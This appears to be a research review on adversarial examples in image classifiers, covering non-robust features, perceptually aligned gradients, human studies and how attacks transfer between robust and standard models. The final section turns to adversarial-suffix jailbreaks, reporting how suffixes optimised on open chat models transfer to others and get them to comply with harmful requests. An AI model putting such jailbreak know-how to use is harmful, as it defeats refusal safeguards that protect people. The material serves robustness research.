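| Perturbed images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

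The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet, where dogs account for 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so guessing would be right 10% of the time.

When the new class was random, the visible content of an image gave no information about its label. The classifier still learned enough from the perturbations to get 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right. Ilyas and colleagues cite an analysis by Gabriel Goh, who found that only a small amount of this accuracy could have come from any visible evidence for the new class that the perturbations added.

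The last row is stronger evidence because every image of one class received the same new label, so all the dogs might become "frogs" and all the frogs "horses". A classifier could fit this training set perfectly by learning what dogs look like and calling them frogs, but it would get almost every test image wrong. The trained classifier got 43.7% of them right, so it learned a good deal from the perturbations even though the visible features also predicted the training labels.

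Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, trying to remove non-robust features from the data. They started from a randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it almost the same way as a given training image. They gave the rebuilt image the training image's label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network. The budgets in the table limit the ℓ2 norm of a change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

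| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard training, images rebuilt with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard training, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Standard training produced a fairly robust classifier when the images contained mainly the features that a robust network uses. The control shows that rebuilding the images does not by itself produce this robustness. But the classifier was much less robust than one trained adversarially, so the procedure only partly separated the two kinds of feature.

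The same account explains why attacks transfer. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features should fool both. To check this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's attacks transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from these images. The explanation predicts this relationship, but five architectures are a small sample.

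Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that don't transfer, and that a classifier trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary images. Researchers are still considering other explanations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so it can't keep them all separate.

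### A worked example with one strong feature and 100 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the two kinds of feature are easy to tell apart. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Suppose there are also 100 weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.3y and variance 1. Each weak feature has the same sign as y only about 62% of the time.

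Averaging the weak features removes most of the noise. The average has mean 0.3y and a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1, so it has the wrong sign only when it falls three standard deviations below its mean:

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{0.1}\right) = \Phi(3) \approx 99.9\%$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A classifier that uses the average is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

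Suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.6. Shifting each weak feature by 0.6 against the label changes the mean of their average from 0.3y to −0.3y, and accuracy falls to Φ(−3), or about 0.1%. The same shift moves a strong feature of +1 only to 0.4, which has the same sign, so the classifier that uses it is still right 95% of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on this data, any classifier with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has at most 19% accuracy under the attack. They also prove that, for linear classifiers and slightly more predictive weak features, standard training produces a classifier that fails under the attack, while adversarial training produces one that keeps 95% accuracy at any budget below 1.

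The example also suggests why people notice some perturbations and not others. A shift of 0.6 is small compared with a weak feature's standard deviation of 1, so no single weak feature looks unusual after the attack. The strong feature is always +1 or −1 in the original data, so any change large enough to reverse its sign is obvious.

The table shows the accuracy that the example predicts for each target model if each attack changes only the features that its source model uses. The attacks have a budget of 1.2, which is enough to turn a strong feature of +1 into −0.2. At a budget of 0.6, no attack can fool the strong-feature model, so there would be no successful attacks on it to transfer to other models.

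| Attack made on | Target using the weak features | Target using the strong feature |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9% | 95% |
| Another weak-feature model | about 0% | 95% |
| Another strong-feature model | 99.9% | 0% |

In the table, attacks transfer between models with the same kind of training but not between models with different kinds. Tsipras and colleagues conclude only that attacks transfer between standard models. The rest of the table extends their example as an illustration, and real networks don't separate the features so cleanly.

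One difference is that the most accurate classifier for this data would also give the strong feature some weight. At a budget of 1.2, an attack that shifted every feature this classifier used would also reverse the strong feature and so fool the robust model. Another difference is that standard image networks probably use many robust features. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, attacks made on adversarially trained networks also fooled standard ones, whereas the example predicts they would have no effect.

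A related model by Ilyas and colleagues explains why a robust classifier's gradient points toward the other class. Its data form two normally distributed clouds, one for each class. The standard classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, so a feature with a tiny variance can dominate the gradient even if the classes barely differ on it. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The weights are 1 and 20, and the gradient lies 76 degrees away from the line between the class averages. Adversarial training effectively increases both variances. With one setting of the formula that Ilyas and colleagues derive, they become about 2.6 and 1.1, and the angle falls to about 14 degrees. Following the gradient then turns a typical member of one class into something close to a typical member of the other.

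### Is adversarial training necessary for the effect?

Other ways of making a classifier robust also produce meaningful perturbations. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's scores:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]$$

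In their main experiments, the ImageNet network underlying the smoothed network had been trained on noisy images but not on attacks. They used PGD to perturb photographs toward a chosen class, with an ℓ2 budget of 40. The perturbed photographs resembled that class when PGD was run against the smoothed network or an adversarially trained one, but not when it was run against a standard network.

With more noise, which makes the classifier more robust but less accurate, PGD tended to produce a single object of the chosen class. With less noise, it scattered parts of the object across the picture. Images that Kaur and colleagues generated from a random starting point also looked like their class but often lacked overall coherence. For example, one picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. The evidence is a set of example pictures, which readers have to judge for themselves.

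Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a more general explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and the small set of natural images among them is called the data manifold. A small change along the manifold gives another plausible image, while a small change off it adds noise. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier has meaningful gradients when it is less sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it, a property they call off-manifold robustness.

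For small changes, the connection follows directly from the definition of a gradient. A small random change u alters the classifier's score by approximately ∇f(x)·u. If P⊥ keeps only the part of a change that points off the manifold, then:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+P_\perp u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} \;\approx\; \frac{\|P_\perp \nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The left side compares the classifier's sensitivity to off-manifold noise with its sensitivity to all noise. The right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. If the left side is small, the gradient must lie mostly along the manifold, so following it changes one plausible image into another.

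Adversarial training penalizes sensitivity in every direction, but it reduces sensitivity more off the manifold than along it. The training images all lie on the manifold, so the classifier has to stay sensitive along it to tell them apart. Sensitivity off the manifold isn't needed for this.

Standard training has no penalty of this kind. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret's result that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy. It therefore uses an adversarially trained classifier to guide an image generator. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on the off-manifold account to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision.

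Srinivas and colleagues found off-manifold robustness in classifiers trained with adversarial training, randomized smoothing or a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. Classifiers with more of this robustness also had gradients closer to those of a generative model, which learns what natural images look like. The comparison quantifies an effect that earlier papers had shown only in pictures, but it measures agreement with another model, not with people. It is still a hypothesis that gradients along the manifold look meaningful to people. More precisely, the hypothesis is that meaningful gradients highlight only the parts of an image that help to identify the class, such as the animal and not the background. This distinction fails when the background also predicts the class, which is common in datasets with many varied classes.

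In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found that the relationship also holds in reverse. Classifiers trained directly to have meaningful gradients became considerably more robust, and robustness increased as the gradients aligned more closely with human perception. Together with the smoothing results, this suggests that meaningful perturbations are a consequence of robustness in general, and that adversarial training is one of several ways to get them.

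### Do the perturbations fool people too?

A picture can look meaningful to a researcher who knows which class to expect, so a better test is to ask people who don't know how the image was made. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because perturbations that fool many networks are more likely to fool another one. They also added a layer to each network that blurred the image away from its centre, as the eye does.

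Each of the 38 participants saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that cut short further processing. The participant then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbation budget was 32, large enough to notice but too small to change the class for someone with unlimited time. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, to check whether any loss of accuracy came from lower image quality. In a second control, they used images that belonged to neither class. For instance, they showed an airplane perturbed toward "dog" when the only options were cat and dog, to test whether the perturbation pushed people toward a particular answer.

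Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations can influence people's choices even when the attacker uses no adversarially trained source model, though only when people see the image very briefly.

Perturbations made with robust networks have a much larger effect on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 with those from versions trained against attacks with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds and asked which of the nine Restricted ImageNet categories it belonged to. The perturbations had ℓ2 budgets of up to 30. Random noise of that size doesn't affect people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130.

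With a budget of 30, perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 made people choose a different category from the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had hardly any effect. When Gaziv and colleagues designed perturbations to suggest a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a real photograph from that category, within the same budget, left people's answers at the baseline level.

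The targeted effect was nearly as strong for ordinary pictures from the internet and social media, at 55%. In follow-up tests, varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the perturbations disrupted people's answers.

The strength of the training also mattered. Perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less, and those from the network trained at 10 had less effect for their size than those from the network trained at 3. This fits the finding of Srinivas and colleagues that a classifier can be either too robust or not robust enough for its gradients to match human perception. Affecting people still typically took a perturbation about twice as large as affecting a second robust network of the same kind.

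Whether the participants in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment were fooled depends on what counts as a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues count any answer that differs from the original image's label. By that standard, nearly all the participants' answers to the strongest perturbations were wrong. But if a perturbation adds a recognizable bird to a picture of a dog, "bird" is a reasonable answer. It is surprising that such a small change can do this, and that a robust network can find it.

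*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also often misclassify CIFAR-10 images altered by common attacks. On these images, a benchmark that keeps the original labels counts a network as wrong for giving the same answer as a person. Robust networks may therefore be closer to human performance than their scores suggest.

Agreement on these images doesn't mean that robust networks generally classify images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) paired classifiers from a set of four adversarially trained ImageNet models and used an image generator to search for images that the two classifiers in a pair confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes with no time limit, with ten people judging each of the 1,008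 images.

Each of the four classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images designed around it. The average was bound to be 50%, because one of the two classifiers had to agree with the participant on every image. None of the four did better than the others, although a simulation showed that a classifier that matched human judgments could have scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time, so ambiguity in the images doesn't explain the classifiers' scores.

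A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. On average, they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The experiment included no standard classifiers, so it can't show whether robust training brought these models closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on smaller images, in which people tended to agree with the robust classifier when it disagreed with a standard one. They also cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which images optimized on adversarially trained networks changed activity in the visual cortex of other primates, in one case more strongly than images from standard networks.

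These results are compatible because adversarial training only controls how a classifier responds to small changes around natural images. It does not directly constrain where the boundary between two classes lies farther away, and Reznik and colleagues searched for images without staying close to any photograph. Among the 17 classifiers, those with higher accuracy under attack showed no clear tendency to agree more with people.

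## Do attacks made on a robust classifier fool more of the other models?

Attacks made on an adversarially trained classifier fool other adversarially trained classifiers more often than attacks made on a standard classifier. Against standard classifiers, the result depends on how strong the adversarial training was, the size of the attack and how closely the two architectures are related. Light adversarial training makes the attacks fool standard classifiers much more often, especially when the attack must produce one chosen wrong class. Heavier training reduces this gain, and in some experiments eliminates it.

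### A little adversarial training helps most

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained ResNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different training budgets. The training budget is the maximum ℓ2 norm of the perturbations used in adversarial training, and it ranged from 0 (standard training) to 1. They then made PGD attacks on each classifier with an ℓ2 budget of 2 and tested the altered images on six standard classifiers with other architectures.

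When any wrong answer counted as a success, attacks made on sources with a training budget of up to 1/8 succeeded slightly more often than attacks made on the standard source. Success peaked at a budget near 1/16 and fell as the budget rose further. The difference was much larger for attacks that had to produce one chosen class. These mostly failed when made on the standard source, but worked far more often with a source whose budget was near 1/16.

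A targeted attack, which aims for a chosen wrong class, is a stricter test of what two models have in common than an untargeted one. An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of its original class, while a targeted attack transfers only if the altered pixels count as evidence for the chosen class in both models.

The same three researchers then used ImageNet in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021). Their sources were ten ready-made ResNet-50 classifiers, each with a different training budget from 0 to 5. They altered 1,000 images, each from a different class, by up to 16 per pixel toward a randomly chosen wrong class. The table shows, for three of the sources, how often standard targets then gave the chosen class.

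| Target | Source budget 0 | Source budget 0.1 | Source budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Average of eight convolutional networks | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image changes each value by only about 0.07 on the 0 to 255 scale. Training against such small changes still raised the average success rate of attacks on the eight convolutional networks from 43.2% to 72.6%. At a training budget of 1, attacks made on the source model fooled DenseNet121 less often than attacks made on the standard model, and success continued to fall at higher budgets.

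The last two targets in the table are transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. One of them, CLIP, also learned from a different task, matching images with captions. Attacks from the standard ResNet-50 almost never transferred to either transformer, and the best source for both had a higher training budget than the best source for convolutional networks.

How robust the source model should be for the best transfer also depends on the attack method. The figures above come from attacks that directly raise the target class's score. When Springer and colleagues used the ordinary training loss instead, average success on the eight convolutional networks was 12.8%, 53.5% and 61.2% for the three sources, so attacks made on the most robust source transferred best. Some adversarial training helped with both methods.

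To find out why, Springer and colleagues looked at the last internal layer of each network, whose numbers summarise the image just before classification. They altered one image until this layer of the source produced almost the same numbers as it did for a second image. They then measured how similar the target's responses to the two images were, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. With Xception as the target, the similarity was 0.46 for the standard source, 0.59 for the source with a budget of 0.1 and 0.40 for the source with a budget of 5. With ViT, the values were 0.07, 0.20 and 0.09.

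By this measure, two standard networks trained on the same photographs may have little in common, while a slightly robust network overlaps more with every standard network tested. Springer and colleagues suggest that strong adversarial training stops a network from using many of the small patterns that standard networks use. An attack on that network therefore doesn't change those patterns.

Attacks made on the standard source, however, hardly transferred to robust ImageNet classifiers with a training budget of 3, even though the attacks were larger than the perturbations used to train those classifiers. The success rate rose substantially as the source became more robust.

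### Results from 36 architectures

Awad and colleagues compared robust and standard sources across a wider range of architectures. They prepared two versions of each of 36 ImageNet architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The standard versions used ready-made weights. The robust versions were trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training that updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient computation. The perturbation budget was 2 per pixel on the 0 to 255 scale.

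Testing all 72 models against each other would have taken too much computing, so the researchers chose four small architectures as sources and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They attacked the same 2,000 images on every source, two from each class, with a budget of 16. Their attack averages the gradient over copies of the image that brighten in steps from black to the original, which helps it transfer between different kinds of network.

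Each row of the table is an average over 32 pairs of source and target. The accuracies before the attack are averages calculated from the published results for each target.

| Source | Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |
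| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |

Attacks made on robust models lowered average accuracy more than attacks made on standard models, especially when the target was also robust. Against robust targets, replacing a standard source with the robust version of the same architecture lowered average accuracy by another 35 points, and accuracy fell further in all 32 pairs. Against standard targets, the same replacement lowered average accuracy by another 6.3 points, and accuracy fell further in 27 of the 32 pairs.

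Awad and colleagues call this a paradox, because a method for defending one model appears to make other defended models less safe. They stress that accuracy was lowest when both the source and target models were robust, but the robust targets were also about 14 points less accurate before any attack. Attacks made on robust sources lowered accuracy by nearly the same number of points on robust and standard targets (51.2 and 51.7), though this was a larger share of the robust targets' original accuracy. The experiment therefore clearly supports the claim that robust sources produce more effective attacks than standard ones, but whether those attacks are most effective against robust targets depends on the measure.

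The transferred attacks had a budget of 16, eight times the budget used in adversarial training, so training had not prepared the targets for changes that large. White-box PGD, which uses the target's own weights, reduced the eight robust targets to 10.1% accuracy on average with a budget of only 5, compared with 13.16% under the transferred attacks. The transfer result therefore shows that a robust source can produce effective large perturbations, but not that it defeats the protection adversarial training provides within its budget.

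Some of the altered images may even resemble another class. Changing every pixel value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 16 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 24. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations with a norm of 30, made using a robust network, usually changed people's answers too. Their participants chose among nine broad categories, not 1,000 classes, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, part of the robust sources' advantage at this budget could come from changing what the picture shows.

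Djilani et al. and Wang et al. also tested smaller attacks, with a budget of 4. Attacks made on robust models still fooled robust targets more often than attacks made on standard models did, but the success rates were much lower, below 10%.

### Smoothness and gradient similarity

A gradient attack on a source transfers if the same change also raises the target's loss. Suppose the attacker moves an image a distance r in the direction of the source's gradient. For small r, the loss of the target G changes by approximately

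$$L_G(x+\delta)-L_G(x)\;\approx\; r\,\|\nabla L_G(x)\|\cos\phi$$

where φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. If the gradients are perpendicular, the cosine is zero and a small step has almost no effect on the target. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, used a similar approximation for the probability of the correct class. When they trained pairs of networks to have less similar gradients, attacks transferred much less between them.

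For larger attacks, the gradient at the original image isn't enough, because the gradient changes as the attack alters the image. In a smooth model it changes slowly, so a direction that works at the original image continues to work farther away. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combines smoothness and gradient similarity to explain the rise and fall that Springer and colleagues found.

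They measure smoothness by σ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. It describes the direction in which the loss curves upward most sharply, and a smaller σ means a smoother model. They then prove a lower bound on the probability that an attack transfers, meaning that both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the altered one. Its simplified form is

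$$\Pr[\text{transfer}]\;\ge\; C-k\sqrt{1-S}$$

S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients on any image in the data, and k is a positive number. C is higher if the source is smoother, if the attack is more likely to fool the source, and if both models are more accurate on unaltered images. So an attack is more likely to transfer from a smooth source whose gradients point in similar directions to the target's. The actual transfer rate may be far above this minimum, especially since S depends only on the image where the gradients are least similar. The bound is therefore more useful for identifying which factors affect transfer than for predicting a rate.

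Adversarial training makes a source smoother. Near a point where the loss is at a minimum, the largest loss within a budget ε is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2$$

Minimising the left side therefore penalises σ, and the penalty grows with the square of the training budget. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, σ fell steeply at small budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to standard targets fell more gradually and kept falling.

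Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how this produces a peak. Let k be 0.5, and suppose a standard source has C = 0.8 and S = 0.2. The bound is then 35%. Light adversarial training might raise C to 0.9 and lower S only to 0.1, which raises the bound to 43%. If heavier training leaves C at 0.9 but lowers S to −0.2, the bound falls back to 35%.

Zhang and colleagues tested this account on source models trained in many different ways. For each target and attack budget, a linear model using only smoothness and gradient similarity explained 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer success. This is strong evidence that the two properties predict transfer, though a correlation across training methods can't prove that they cause it.

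The reason gradient similarity falls is less certain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adversarial training changes the data a network learns from. Many attacked images lie off the set of natural images, so robust and standard networks in effect learn from different distributions. As evidence, they trained source models on images altered in other ways, such as by blending two photographs or cutting out a region. Most of these sources had gradients less similar to those of standard targets, and their attacks transferred less. This fits the hypothesis, but the alterations are quite unlike adversarial perturbations.

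In the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which replaces a label such as "100% dog" with a slightly less certain one. It lowered transfer to a ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 47.5% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. The ready-made classifiers that Awad and colleagues used as standard sources may have been trained with similar techniques, but Awad and colleagues trained their robust convolutional networks without extra image alterations. Some of the 6.3-point advantage against standard targets could therefore come from differences other than adversarial training. The 35-point advantage against robust targets is much harder to explain this way.

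### Why did Mądry and colleagues find that robust sources were worse?

The two studies agree on robust targets. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, attacks from robust sources also caused more errors in robust targets than attacks from standard sources did. The studies appear to conflict on standard targets, where Mądry and colleagues found 28.2% error with a robust source and 93.4% with a standard one, while Awad and colleagues found that attacks from robust sources were slightly more effective.

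One difference between the experiments is the size of the attack relative to the source's training budget. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 for both training and attacks, so their robust networks resisted many of the attacks made on them. A perturbation that fails on its source is less likely to fool other models. Awad and colleagues attacked with a budget of 16, eight times the training budget. White-box PGD with a budget of only 5 had already reduced their four robust sources to between 3.8% and 8.1% accuracy, so the larger attacks probably fooled the sources on nearly every image.

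Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the attack budget can matter. They made PGD attacks on standard and adversarially trained source models for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and tried them on four standard target models. The table gives the average success rate, counting any wrong answer as a success.

| Attack budget | Standard source | Adversarially trained source | Difference in points |
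|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.3% | 16.6% | 5.3 |
| 8 | 27.1% | 58.1% | 31.1 |
| 16 | 59.1% | 97.1% | 38.0 |

The robust source was better at every budget, and its advantage grew with the budget, from about 5 points to 38. On CIFAR-10, however, the standard source did better against one target, DenseNet121, at a budget of 4 (70.7% compared with 65.3%) and slightly better at 8, and the two were equal at 16. The bound may explain why budget matters, since it implies that smoothness is more important when an attack moves farther from the original image. In line with this, the correlation between smoothness and transfer to a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 rose from 0.54 at a budget of 4 to 0.75 at 16, while the correlation with gradient similarity fell from 0.91 to 0.76.

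The other important difference is architecture. Mądry and colleagues used the same architecture for source and target in the comparison above, while Awad and colleagues mostly used different ones. Attacks transfer very easily between standard networks with the same architecture, which leaves a robust source little room to do better.

Their exceptions support this explanation. The standard source was better in five of the 32 pairs with a standard target, and four of these five pairs involved related architectures. For example, attacks made on the standard EfficientNet-B0 reduced the standard EfficientNet-B7's accuracy to 14.4%, while attacks made on the robust B0 reduced it to 22.9%. The standard version was also the better source between DenseNet121 and DenseNet201, and between a small and a larger vision transformer.

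The strength of the source's training probably isn't the main difference, even though the training budgets were 8 and 2. A change of 8 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, and a change of 2 to every value in a 224 × 224 ImageNet image has a norm of about 3. Springer and colleagues found that the best sources were trained with ℓ2 budgets near 1/16 on CIFAR-10 and near 0.1 on ImageNet. By this rough conversion, both groups trained their robust sources at about 30 times the budget that worked best on the same dataset.

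The budgets, architectures and accuracies are reported, but the claim that they explain the reversal is an inference. The two studies also used different datasets and attack methods, and neither varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would repeat Mądry and colleagues' comparison with larger attacks and then, separately, with unrelated architectures.

### Do robust networks become more alike?

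If robust networks learn similar features, an attack on one should often work on another. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) tested for this similarity in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*. They argued that common measures overstate how similar networks are, because some features occur together in photographs, so two networks can respond alike even if they rely on different features. To avoid this, they rebuilt images to contain only the features one network uses, then compared how networks responded to them. Networks with different architectures were less alike than earlier measures suggested, but they became more alike as their robustness increased.

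Springer and colleagues had used a related test in their CIFAR-10 paper. They rebuilt test images with Ilyas and colleagues' method, using networks with different training budgets, then checked whether other networks classified the rebuilt images correctly. The table shows the results for a standard network and for a robust one with a training budget of 1/2.

| Network used to rebuild the images | Accuracy of a standard network | Accuracy of a robust network |
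|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.3% | 9.9% |
| Training budget 1/32 | 83.7% | 11.1% |
| Training budget 1/4 | 75.1% | 70.5% |
| Training budget 1 | 56.3% | 70.0% |

A standard network could use most of the information in images rebuilt with a slightly robust network, and much of it in images rebuilt with more robust ones. But the robust network did no better than the 10% expected from guessing on images rebuilt with a standard network. This asymmetry was weaker when Springer and colleagues repeated the test on nine ImageNet categories. The attacks of Awad and colleagues showed a similar asymmetry, transferring well from robust sources to standard targets but poorly in the opposite direction.

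They suggest that the overlap arises because many non-robust features are small parts of larger, visible patterns. A robust network might recognise the shape of a whole dog, while a standard network also uses the texture of its nose. An attack that changes the dog's shape is likely to disturb the texture too, but a slight change to the texture can leave the shape intact.

They tested this idea with the version of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment in which every image of one class receives the same wrong label. Training on those images teaches the network to associate visible features with the wrong class, so if the two kinds of feature were unrelated, it should score below chance on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. On images rebuilt with adversarially trained networks, it instead scored between 11.0% and 16.6% for CIFAR-10, slightly above the 10% expected by chance,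 and between 18.4% and 24.4% for the ImageNet categories, where chance is 11%.

The example of one strong feature and 100 weak ones roughly predicts three of the four results of Awad and colleagues, but not the damage that attacks from robust sources did to standard targets. This also explains that failure, because an attacker in the example can change the strong feature without changing the weak ones, while in a photograph the small patterns are often part of the large one.

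Zhang and colleagues found that two networks' gradients are also more alike when both are robust. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 was 0.14 with standard training and 0.18 with light adversarial training for both. Attack success changed much more. Against a VGG16 with stronger adversarial training, attacks from a source model with standard training worked 22.5% of the time, while attacks from one with the same adversarial training as the target worked 69.6%.

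Awad and colleagues give a similar explanation, based on maps of the pixels that contributed most to a classifier's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, the map for a robust DenseNet121 highlighted the head, body and legs, while the map for the standard version highlighted feather texture and patches of background. The tests with rebuilt images are better evidence, because a few example pictures can illustrate a mechanism without showing how common it is.

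Adversarial training makes networks more alike, but attacks between robust networks still transfer better when the source and target have the same type of architecture. In the pair-by-pair results of Awad and colleagues, attacks between robust convolutional networks left the target with 9.0% accuracy on average, and attacks from the small robust vision transformer left the larger one with 6.9%. Attacks from the robust transformer left robust convolutional networks with 23.8%, and attacks in the other direction left the transformer with 19.3%.

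### Should evaluations score a defence on outgoing transfer?

Developers usually judge a defence by how well the defended model resists attacks. Awad and colleagues propose also measuring how well attacks made on that model work against other models. Adversarial training benefits whoever runs the defended model, but if the model's weights are public, anyone can use it to create attacks on models that other people run. Measuring only the defended model's resistance misses this harm.

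Operators of other robust models are the most exposed. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, robust targets kept about three quarters of their accuracy against attacks made on standard models, but a fifth against attacks made on robust ones. If most of the available source models were standard, publishing the first good robust one could considerably increase the risk to these operators.

The main reply is that attackers can train robust sources themselves. Adversarial training is publicly known, and the method that Awad and colleagues used to train 36 models was designed to reduce the computation it requires. Attackers may not even need to train a model, because the robust ResNet-50s that Springer and colleagues used in 2021 were already public, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. Withholding one more robust classifier, or giving it a poor score, would do little to stop an attacker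 who can download another.

Developers are also unlikely to release the best source against standard models as a defence, because a training budget of 0.1 gives almost no useful protection. An attacker could easily train one, though. Zhang and colleagues found that other training methods that make a model smoother often produced better sources than adversarial training did. One of these, sharpness-aware minimisation, is a popular way to improve accuracy on new images. At a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, attacks made on a source trained this way fooled a ResNet-50 97.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the adversarially trained source. If outgoing transfer is worth scoring as a risk, ordinary models should therefore be scored too.

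This reply weakens the case for withholding a defence more than the case for measuring. Training a robust ImageNet classifier still takes a lot of computing, which is why Springer and colleagues used ready-made ones. An attacker with less funding may do the same. Measurements would also help operators of robust models choose which public sources to include in their own tests, even if nobody withholds anything.

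A single score would be hard to interpret, though. The same source model can be good against robust targets and poor against standard ones, and its rank can change with the attack budget. A low score could also reflect misleading gradients, which make a model a poor source without making it safer. It would be more useful to report how much a new model improves on the best source already available, separately for standard and robust targets and at attack budgets that the targets' training covers. That improvement is probably small for a robust classifier similar to many public ones. It could be larger for the first robust model of a new architecture, because attacks transferred much better between networks of the same kind.

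## Does refusal training protect a language model against jailbreaks made on other models?

In the widest test of open chat models, suffixes made on other models almost never worked on models trained with preference optimisation, but they often worked on models whose refusal training used only example conversations. The test can't show that preference optimisation caused this difference, and jailbreaks written in ordinary prose work on some models that resist suffixes.

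### The 2023 claim that suffixes work on many models

The belief that suffixes transfer widely comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They searched for suffixes that worked on 25 harmful requests and on several small, open Vicuna and Guanaco chat models, then tried them on 388 new requests and on commercial models whose weights they couldn't see. The table shows how often each model complied.

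| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
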